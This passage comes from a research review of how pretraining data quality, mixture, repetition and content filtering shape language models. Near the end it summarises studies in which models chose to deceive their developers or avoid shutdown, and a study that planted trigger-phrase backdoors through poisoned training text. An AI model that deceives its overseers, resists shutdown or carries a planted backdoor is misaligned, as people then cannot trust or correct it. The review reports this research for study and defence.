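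Corruption reduced the effective amount of data for language modelling almost exactly as classical theory predicts for simple random noise. In the paper's formula, the effective amount of data is D × Q^(γ/β), and γ/β is 1.01, compared with a classical value of 1. The researchers conclude that models tolerate corruption better than expected, because γ is well below the values of 1 or 2 that classical theories suggest. But those values describe how the effective amount of data shrinks, so they should be compared with γ/β instead of γ. Only the translation models, at 0.69, were more tolerant, and their data was damaged more mildly, with tokens blanked out instead of replaced with wrong ones.

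The law has other limits. Each set of experiments used one size of model, so the fits could not separate A/N^α from E or show whether noise harms larger models less. The noise was also artificial and evenly spread, which may be why a single term was enough to describe its effect. Random swaps leave a dataset's subject matter unchanged, whereas a filter changes which subjects and styles remain. In the work of Ardalani and colleagues, filtering changed every constant.

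For the same reason, Q does not measure bias or harmful content. A well-written page of racial abuse has a Q of 1, and so does a dataset in which every engineer is a man. Subramanyam and colleagues also sketch a broader definition of Q that combines noise, poor coverage of subjects, repetition and the share of machine-written text. Poor coverage is the closest of these to the critics' concern about who is represented, but the experiments varied only noise.

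### Redundant text and slowing returns

Even uncorrupted text is less useful if much of it repeats what the rest contains. For *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 models, with 20 million to 7 billion parameters, to find out why large runs often improve more slowly than earlier scaling laws predict. They call this slowdown sub-scaling and attribute it to redundant data and to training small models on too much text.

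One way to measure redundancy is to represent each piece of text as a point in space, group similar points into clusters, and calculate how tightly the points are packed. By this measure, the Pile had a density of 0.64. Deduplication reduced it to 0.56, and selecting less text from the crowded clusters reduced it to 0.47. Models trained on the denser text gained less from each additional batch of samples than models trained on the sparser text, at both 100 million and 800 million parameters.

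The explanation is intuitive, but the mathematics behind it is weak. In Chen and colleagues' equation for dense data, the total information a model has gained shrinks as samples are added, so performance would fall toward zero with more training. They presumably meant the gain from each new sample. Density is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a page of gibberish may resemble no other page and so lower a dataset's density without improving it.

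Their final formula for loss contains no measure of density. It multiplies the data term and the model-size term of the standard 2022 law by factors that depend only on D/N, the number of tokens per parameter. By their fitted values, going from 20 tokens per parameter to 1,900, the ratio of the smallest Llama 3 model, raises the data term by about 30% and the model-size term by about 26%. For runs of 500 billion tokens, the formula's average prediction error was 0.2%, compared with 2.5% for the standard law. For runs of 5 billion tokens, the standard law was slightly more accurate.

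Chen and colleagues find that training small models for a long time brings smaller gains than the standard law predicts, and the new formula captures this. Redundant text also seems to slow improvement, but they adjust for it by fitting a separate factor to each dataset after training, so a developer can't use that factor to predict how a new dataset will behave.

### Better text compared with better models

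Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the effects of changes in data and in model design from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a public text collection and a published recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo 2. They then paired recipes and collections from different years and trained models on these pairings, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run.

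Patel and Han could not rank these models by loss. If they had tested every model on its own collection's held-out text, the losses would have reflected how predictable each collection was. In an extreme case, even a perfect model of the bigram text of Barkeshli and colleagues would have a loss of 5.40, far worse than a mediocre model of ordinary web text. Testing all the models on one fixed text would have favoured whichever collection resembled it most. Patel and Han therefore used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. These scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

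At 10¹⁹ operations, better data raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold between 2019 and 2025, so a model trained on the newer text needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. Better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, since adding a separate effect for each recipe and each collection accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If they are fully independent, the combined gain is about 44-fold.

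The newer collections are much larger, but size probably explains little of the gain. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations would train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion, enough for that run without repetition. The main change was in which tokens the model received. OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, much like the text used to derive the 2020 scaling law. The 2025 collection, Ultra-FineWeb, selects pages from the whole web with a classifier trained to predict which ones will improve a model's performance.

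That may also overstate the newer data's advantage. Filters of this kind tend to favour explanatory pages, which are useful for answering multiple-choice questions. Some of the 12-fold gain could therefore come from a closer match between the text and the tests. The same corpus might show a smaller advantage in dialogue or fiction, which the benchmarks hardly cover.

Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so every poor page takes up room that a better page could have used. A large model may have room for almost everything and be able to tell useful pages from useless ones. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a developer who trains far past the compute-optimal point would have to repeat it dozens of times. Much of the work on model design was also meant to make large runs possible rather than to save compute, for example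 by keeping training stable across many thousands of chips, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ operations can't show that benefit.

They also note that selecting from a fixed stock of text can improve it only so far. If data has been the main source of progress in pretraining, further gains may depend on how well machine-written text can add to that stock, which they did not test.

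## Experiments that change the mixture or repeat the data

Quality filters change the balance of subjects in a dataset as a side effect. *Organize the Web* (2025) reports that choosing that balance deliberately improves even already filtered data. To measure the effect of the balance alone, researchers keep the number of tokens fixed and vary the share from each source. The standard formula has no term for these shares, so a developer would have to refit the constants for each new mixture.

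*Chameleon* (2025) compares two mixtures of SlimPajama, a cleaned public collection of web pages, books, code and papers, by training a 684-million-parameter model on each. One mixture came from the paper's own method and the other from *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The table converts the two models' perplexities into loss.

| Held-out text | Chameleon's mixture | Ye and colleagues' mixture |
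|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 2.12 | 2.02 |
| Code (GitHub) | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| Books | 3.67 | 3.81 |
| Common Crawl | 3.69 | 3.79 |
| C4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |

The second mixture was better for papers and code and worse for everything else, which fits its composition. According to the summary *An empirical discovery of predictable mixture-loss relationships*, a quarter of its tokens came from arXiv, compared with 4.5% in the default mixture it was meant to improve. Chameleon's mixture has a lower average loss, by about 0.03 nats, when these five kinds of text are weighted equally, but it would have a higher loss on a validation set of only papers and code. The comparison is a little unfair to Ye and colleagues, who had chosen their weights to suit a different collection, the Pile.

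### Fitting a law to mixtures

Ye and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts such losses before training. They began with two sources, GitHub code and web pages, and trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on mixtures with between 25% and 75% code. Each equal increase in the share of code cut the loss on code, above a floor, by the same factor. With several sources, the formula becomes:

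L_i = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + …)

L_i is the loss on text of kind i, and r_1, r_2 and so on are the shares of the sources. The constant t_ij measures how much source j helps with text of kind i, and is negative if the source helps. Ye and colleagues rejected a power law because it would make the loss infinite at a share of zero, whereas a model trained without code can still predict some of it from what it learned from other text.

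They then trained on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages, fitted the formula to 24 of them and predicted the losses for the other eight. The average error was about 0.04 nats for code and less than 0.01 for books and web pages. Guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have been off by 0.88 nats for code and by at least 0.10 for the other two.

To see how a developer would use such a law, suppose a model of fixed size is trained on a fixed number of tokens, where r is the share of code and the rest is prose. Suppose also that the loss is 0.8 + 1.2e^(−4r) on code and 2.6 + 0.8e^(−3(1−r)) on prose.

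| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on prose | Average, half code and half prose | Average, one-tenth code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.60 | 2.65 | 2.13 | 2.55 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 2.70 | 1.93 | 2.54 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 2.78 | 1.87 | 2.60 |
| 70% | 0.87 | 2.93 | 1.90 | 2.72 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 3.19 | 2.01 | 2.96 |

Raising r, the share of code in the training data, always lowers the loss on code and raises the loss on prose. The average loss on a validation set containing both is lowest at about 53% code if half the set is code, and at about 21% if one-tenth is. A developer can use the law to find either minimum, but has to decide how much each kind of text should count.

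Fitting the mixing law at full scale would take dozens of expensive runs. Ye and colleagues therefore trained small models and used ordinary scaling laws to project each mixture's loss to a larger model and a longer run. They then fitted the mixing law to these projections. For a model with one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the mixture they chose did as well as the default mixture would have done with 48% more training steps.

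### One law for size, data and mixture

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the mixture into the 2022 law directly. Their simpler version, the additive law, is:

L = E + 1/(C_1 h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here h_1 to h_k are the shares of the k sources, and L is the loss on one target, which need not be among the sources. The constants C and γ describe how useful each source is for that target. Because the mixture term contains neither N nor D, a poor mixture raises the loss floor. Under the corrected 2022 law, a rise of 0.02 nats would cancel the gain from doubling Chinchilla's training set.

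A second version, the joint law, also lets A and B depend on the shares. Letting the exponents vary as well reduced the average error for language models only from 1.30% to 1.21%. This result is milder than that of Ardalani and colleagues, who found that filtering changed every constant, though Shukor and colleagues were mixing whole sources rather than filtering within one.

They fitted the laws to language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 46 billion tokens from SlimPajama's seven sources. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on mixtures not used in the fitting. The additive law's average error was 0.31% on C4, 0.58% on Common Crawl, 1.17% on code, 2.09% on arXiv and 4.45% on Wikipedia. For a loss of 2 nats, an error of 4.45% is about 0.09 nats, more than three times the gap that the corrected 2022 law predicts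 between Chinchilla and Gopher. The joint law cut the error on Wikipedia to 2.09% but doubled the error on code.

The small runs together used about four times the compute of the seven-billion-parameter test run. A developer would need fewer small runs in practice, since 10 to 20 mixtures were enough in a follow-up experiment with four to eight sources.

Shukor and colleagues also used the additive law to choose two mixtures and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each. They chose one to minimise the average loss over the seven sources and the other to minimise the loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality text that developers use in later training. Each model had the lowest loss on its own target. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, the model trained on the OpenHermes mixture scored 37%, compared with 32% for the average-loss mixture and 25%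 for SlimPajama's default mixture. Guessing among the four answers would also give 25%. But the model trained on the default mixture did best on the harder of two science tests, scoring 43% against 40% for the others.

### Whether the best mixture stays the same at scale

Under the additive law, the best mixture is the same for every model size and training length. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains that this assumes mixtures keep their ranking across scales. *RegMix*, another method for choosing mixtures, relies on the same assumption. Its researchers trained very small models on many mixtures, fitted a regression to the results and used it to pick a mixture for a model 1,000 times as large. Of 64 models with one billion parameters, the one trained on the chosen mixture performed best.

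That is good evidence for models with up to a billion parameters, but the evidence for larger models is mixed. Using the joint law, Shukor and colleagues found that larger models of images and text did better with a higher share of text, though in practice the additive law's single mixture performed about as well. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) argues that earlier mixing laws extrapolate poorly to large models and proposes one in which the effect of the mixture depends on model size. The paper tests this law on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for any one token, and reports higher benchmark scores than other methods with less compute.

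Some failures come from how the laws are fitted, as they did with the laws of 2020 and 2022. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that existing mixing methods gave inconsistent results because they set the constants of their laws inaccurately. The paper's own method estimates the constants and adjusts the mixture throughout training.

### Shares of languages

Languages can be treated like any other data source, and raising one language's share means taking tokens from the rest. This loss would matter less if better text in one language also improved performance in the others. Datology AI, a company that curates training data, tested this with pairs of languages. Curating the English text improved performance in 12 of 13 other languages, by an average of 3.9% relative to the uncurated baseline. Curating the other language improved performance in English by 1.2%. Curation designed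 for a particular language had much larger effects in that language, up to 16.9%.

The company also reports that mixtures with less than 8% of their tokens in languages other than English remain "remarkably effective". Datology AI built a corpus of 20 trillion tokens. At that size, 8% would be 1.6 trillion tokens, or about 120 billion for each of 13 languages if divided equally. Many languages have far less public text than that.

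These results support improving the quality of a small share, but they are weaker evidence that a small share is enough. The three tests were MMLU, a set of science questions, and a reading-comprehension test, and the first two were originally written in English. A model can answer a translated physics question with knowledge it learned in English, but it has to learn regional idioms, local politics or ordinary conversational style mostly from text in the language itself. Datology AI also sells the kind of curation it found to work.

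### What a repeated token is worth

A developer who wants a larger share of a scarce language or subject in the training mixture eventually has to repeat text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens of fresh text, and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens for four epochs, or passes through the data. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

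Their law replaces the number of training tokens with a smaller, effective number. If a dataset has U unique tokens and the model trains on D tokens in total, counting repeats, the effective number is U + η(D − U), where η is the average value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. Four epochs over 100 billion unique tokens at η = 0.9 would be worth 370 billion fresh tokens. As the number of epochs increases, η falls, so the effective number levels off.

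Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly measured η, the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one, by comparing repeated runs with runs on fresh text. Their models had 23 million to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. η fell to one-half at about four or five epochs in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs in runs of 300 tokens per parameter.

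Repetition can also do harm, which the formula for effective data does not allow. Even if η were zero, the repeated tokens would only be useless. But in about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the model finished with a higher loss than after a single epoch on the same text. They describe the cost of repetition, compared with fresh text, by a separate penalty:

ΔL = 0.0203 z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U

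R is the number of epochs, N is the number of parameters including embeddings, and the penalty is in bits per byte. For the same text and number of epochs, making the model ten times as large makes the penalty nearly 12 times as large. In separate runs on a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with two billion.

Four epochs is not a general limit, because the number of epochs does not fully determine the loss. Spreading the repeats out works better than training on the same portion several times in a row, which raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Text that is easier to predict also deteriorates faster when repeated. The training method matters too, according to *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), which cites a finding that when data is fixed and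 compute is plentiful, the best setting for weight decay, which discourages a model from memorising, is about 30 times the usual one.

### Why the best filter depends on compute

Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens and a filter that keeps the best tenth. A run of 100 billion tokens can use each of the kept tokens once. A run of a trillion tokens has to use each one ten times, and fresh text of somewhat lower quality may be more useful than another pass. The best filter therefore becomes less strict as compute grows.

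Goyal and colleagues (2024) made this argument for image-text models in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They sorted image-caption pairs into pools by quality and fitted a curve to each pool. They then used the curves to estimate how well combinations of pools would work, without training on those combinations. By the same reasoning, LAION's looser filter for its second dataset may have suited long training runs, which had to repeat the first dataset many times.

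Small experiments can mislead developers because they repeat scarce text less than the full run will. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) studied this by mixing web pages with WikiText, a set of about 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles. When WikiText makes up 20% of the mixture, a test run of 600 million tokens passes through it about once, and a run 16 times as long passes through it about 16 times.

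Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 1.17 billion parameters on many mixtures of WikiText and web pages and measured its loss on held-out WikiText. The best mixture in the shortest runs, which used about a sixteenth of the full number of tokens, had 85 percentage points more WikiText than the best mixture in the full-length runs. The best full-length mixture must therefore have been at least 85% web pages, even though the test contained none.

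The proposed remedy is to shrink the scarce dataset in proportion to the run. If both are a sixteenth of their full size, the number of repeats stays the same. This reduced the error to 10 points. For the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters, the method did worse than ordinary short runs. Ordinary extrapolation from runs of four different lengths was also accurate, but those runs used 94% as many tokens as the full run, too many for a test meant to save compute.

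### InfoLaw

*InfoLaw*, published in May 2026 by a team mostly at ByteDance, combines quality and repetition in one quantity that takes the place of compute. The team deduplicated English text from Common Crawl, which left 3.7 trillion tokens, and scored every document with two quality classifiers. They sorted the documents into six buckets, from the best 5% to the worst 20%, and built training sets that drew on the buckets in different proportions. They call the new quantity information:

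information = Σ f_d M_d log K (1 − e^(−λR_d / log K))

The sum runs over the buckets. For bucket d, M_d is the number of unique tokens in the training set, R_d is the average number of times each appears, and f_d is the information in each token. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ sets how fast a model learns the information, so repeats lose their value sooner when λ is higher.

The team assumed that f_d shrinks by a constant factor from one bucket to the next and that λ grows with model size. They fitted both to 27 runs, training nine models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on each of three mixtures. In the fit, a token in the second bucket has about 40% as much information as one in the best bucket, and one in the third has about 16%. Another pass through the best bucket is therefore worthwhile until its value falls to about 40% of the first pass's value.

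When plotted against information, the results for different mixtures fell on a single curve, L = 3.7373 × information^(−0.0441). Doubling the information lowers L by 3%. On new mixtures and larger models, up to seven billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, the curve's average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96%. An ordinary curve of loss against compute, fitted to the same small models, predicted lower losses for the large models than they achieved.

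However, the team calculated L from accuracy on five benchmarks, mostly school-style science questions, general knowledge and common sense, rather than from the usual loss on held-out text. Small errors in L are also less impressive if the mixtures differ little. Across 25 new mixtures for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.76, so the predictions accounted for a little under 60% of the variation. Predictions this accurate are useful for discarding poor mixtures but may not identify the best one.

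Researchers can also use the law to choose a mixture for each budget. The mixtures below assume a stock of 500 billion tokens, of which the best 5% is 25 billion.

| Parameters | Training tokens | From the best 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Passes through the best 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
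| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | 0.4% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

Longer runs and larger models need a broader mixture, as Goyal and colleagues' argument implies. Chai and Xiong's results would suggest fewer than sixteen passes for a seven-billion-parameter model, but they compared another pass with fresh text of the same kind. Here the alternative to another pass is worse text. The ByteDance team tested its recommended mixture for a 2.5-billion-parameter model, and it beat the other mixtures they tried, but the recommendations in the table are extrapolations.

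InfoLaw covers one language and one source. It broadens the mixture only by accepting text with lower classifier scores, which does not ensure that the mixture includes any particular group or dialect.

### Marin's mixture

Marin, an open project to build language models, published its method for choosing a mixture in September 2026. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team gathered 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed 2.13 trillion of them. To keep models from memorising benchmark answers, the team also removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, which took out another 14 billion tokens.

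They sorted the remaining documents into 40 topics and five levels of quality, for a total of 200 buckets. The quality thresholds differed for code, prose and mathematics. They then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the buckets, tested them on benchmarks, and fitted a regression that predicts the scores from the 200 sampling weights. They based the final mixture on those predictions.

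Marin used this system for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) gives the plan as training on 18 trillion tokens, including text for coding, science and AI agents. The stock of about 23 trillion tokens was large enough to use each document at most once, so repetition was partly a choice. Held writes that some documents are worth repeating many times, while lower-quality ones still help because much of a model's input in use is messy. The run finished on 5 November. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks an update to the mixture and a second phase of it during the run, whereas Shukor and colleagues' law assumes that the mixture stays fixed.

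In a regression of this kind, what counts as good data depends on the benchmarks. Ai2, a nonprofit institute that trains open models, studied the same approach with 24 topics and 52 tests of mathematics, code and commonsense question answering. Most such tests have short answers that a program can check, so models score better when trained on text that explains facts, works through problems or contains working code. The results can contradict a developer's intuition. In *RegMix*, general web text had a stronger positive correlation with performance than Wikipedia did.

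The choice of tests can greatly change which mixture a search selects. For *CLIMB*, researchers at Nvidia searched for the best mixture for social science questions and gained 5% over random sampling. A developer who wanted a good conversationalist or a good translator of Swahili would need to test those abilities, or nothing in the search would favour the text that teaches them. Folk tales and teenagers' forum posts do little for a mathematics score, so a regression on such scores would give them few tokens even if the developer had collected plenty of both.

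Removing benchmark answers does not solve this problem, because the mixture can still favour text that resembles the tests. Adding tests would help, but each new test requires another judgement about which abilities matter and how much. Marin has at least published the data from its small runs, so outsiders can examine how different mixtures affected the scores.

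## Experiments that change the content and measure behaviour

A training mixture that raises benchmark scores may also change how often a model insults people or which dangerous facts it can state, and most benchmarks test neither. Several groups have therefore changed the content of the training text and measured the model's behaviour. In most of these experiments, behaviour changed much more than overall loss or benchmark scores, and models with better scores sometimes behaved worse.

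### Filters for toxicity and quality

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They identified toxic pages with the Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that people had rated for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. They judged quality with the classifier Google used on the training data for its PaLM and GLaM models. This classifier favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites.

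Removing toxic pages made the models produce less toxic text, and stricter filters had a larger effect. But it also made the models worse at recognising toxicity, a skill that content moderation depends on, and lowered their scores on most question-answering tests. Removing low-quality pages raised most question-answering scores and improved toxicity detection by about 2%, but it also made the models' output more toxic.

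Books may explain part of this. In the Pile, they scored high for quality but contained much more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. When Longpre and colleagues left out the books, about 7% of the data, toxic output fell by about 6%. Books cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxic output.

Filtering also leaves less text, which could itself lower the scores. The table gives the results for four filters on C4.

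| Pages removed | Share of text left | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0% |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

The first three filters removed similar amounts but had quite different effects, so it matters which pages are removed. But Longpre and colleagues did not remove pages at random for comparison, so it remains uncertain how much losing toxic text in particular harms performance.

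*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares models trained on different versions of a deliberately small training set in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences reduced the models' measured bias significantly and hurt their performance slightly. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but reduced bias less. In this case, the performance loss came from having less text, and the larger reduction in bias came from removing toxic text. When a language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, performance rose slightly but bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

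A developer who looked only at question answering would have chosen Longpre and colleagues' quality filter and missed the rise in toxic output. The researchers used the Perspective API both to select pages for removal and to score the models' output, so any kind of abuse it fails to detect would have stayed in the training text and gone uncounted in the results.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

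Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic training text still does harm once a developer has tried to suppress toxicity. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, which made up between 5% and 25% of the total.

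They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including a prompt asking for respectful output; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers; and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups. Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

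| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model before treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and larger shares made the steered model more toxic again.

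Adding 4chan data raised toxicity by a fifth on ToxiGen and by nearly half on a second test, Real Toxicity Prompts. Measuring loss alone would have revealed almost none of this, because loss rose by less than 1%. Scores on MMLU, which tests school and professional subjects, even improved with a moderate amount of 4chan data.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts share directions. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated, more common concepts, so that steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. With more toxic examples, toxicity gets a more distinct direction.

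Li and colleagues measure this overlap, which they call entanglement, as the largest absolute cosine similarity between one concept's direction and any other's. It is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 patterns, the entanglement of rare patterns dropped sharply as those patterns became more common in the training data. In the language models, the researchers tested how well a simple classifier could detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the network. When 4chan made up 25% of the training data, average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than without it, but more heads were highly accurate, which matters because steering acts only on the 30 most accurate heads.

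The loss figures support this explanation better for weak steering than for strong steering. Weak steering raised the loss of both models by 0.03, but lowered the toxicity score by 33 points in the 4chan model and by only 5 in the other. Strong steering raised the loss of the 4chan model by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the other model.

A fair comparison therefore requires roughly equal damage to both models. The 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering had similar losses, 2.85 and 2.88. The 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). The DPO results are more consistent, since the 4chan model also did much better on Real Toxicity Prompts (13.0 compared with 29.7) at nearly the same loss.

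Timing may matter as well as quantity. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data sources fixed and varied when measures such as rephrasing harmful text began. Starting from the beginning of training separated safe and harmful text most cleanly in the models' internal representations and made the models easier to steer, which fits Li and colleagues' account. With ordinary text generation, however, the models were often most robust when the measures began after 20% to 60% of the training tokens.

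### Text about how AI systems behave

Much web text discusses AI, often in stories or warnings about machines that deceive people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text influences a model's choices. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One version of the training data left out most of this text. Two others included extra machine-written documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

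Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In the "misaligned" one, the AI system might deceive its developers or avoid a shutdown. The extra documents covered situations from one set of questions but not the other.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
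| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the figures for ordinary text are weak evidence of a harmful tendency. The effect of the good examples is much clearer. It extended to situations the documents did not cover and persisted through later training. After that training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained on good examples did so 9% of the time.

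The model with extra bad examples also finished below the ordinary one after this later training. Like Li and colleagues, Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target afterwards.

Standard benchmarks would have misled a developer choosing between these versions. The average score on seven of them was 49% for ordinary text, 48% for filtered text and 45% for the version with good examples throughout. Tice and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance may account for some of these small differences. Their questions also test only which action a model selects in a short written scenario, and it may act differently in a long task with real tools.

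### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. They wanted the models to lack this knowledge altogether because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. Their strictest filter used a list of key terms and removed about 8% of the documents from the main training stage. A milder version passed some flagged documents to a classifier for a second check. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

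O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with harmless questions on related subjects. Multiple-choice questions can be misleading here, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without being shown the others. The filtered models scored near chance on that version.

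The filtered models showed no apparent decline in general ability, including common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge of subjects other than biology. Ordinary benchmarks would therefore not have detected the change. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the older safeguards.

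A filtered model could still answer a question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because filtering kept it from learning the subject but did not make it refuse to help. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material, blocked this use of supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and supplied text together.

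These results seem to conflict with the benefits of training on toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects knowledge and tendencies differently. A scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of its sources. Rudeness needs no special knowledge, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text. This is still a hypothesis, and Tice and colleagues' results complicate it, because removing text about AI reduced a tendency, though less than adding good examples did.

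Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of removing content from training data changes with scale. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained compute-optimal models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some filters removed whole documents, and others removed only the medical tokens. With the second kind, a news report about a war could stay in the data without its sentences on disease.

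At the largest size, a model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting compute to about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size because the filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly with scale, with a smaller exponent.

Longpre and colleagues found another effect of content that was stronger in larger models. When the training text and a test came from different years, each year of difference lowered the average score by about 0.4 points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.08 in one with 20 million. Experiments on very small models can therefore miss the effects of content.

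Rathi and Radford could detect the missing medical knowledge from loss only because they measured loss separately on medical articles. Loss on other scientific and philosophical papers changed far less. Most of the difference would have been hidden in a general validation set, because medicine makes up only a small share of the text.

A developer can still teach a model to decline questions about a subject that was removed from its training data. After the same refusal training, models trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. Models trained without medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford argue that a model can recognise a removed subject because its terms are unfamiliar. Toxic text is harder to recognise this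 way because its words also occur in harmless contexts.

The makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two models trained on biological sequences, excluded certain viral data from training, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Later retraining Evo 2 on excluded data improved some of its risky abilities, but nobody knows how well an unfiltered version would have performed.

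### A nearly constant number of malicious documents

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour can also add text to the web and hope that a developer collects it as training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much malicious text it takes to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Their main backdoor made the model produce gibberish. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter.

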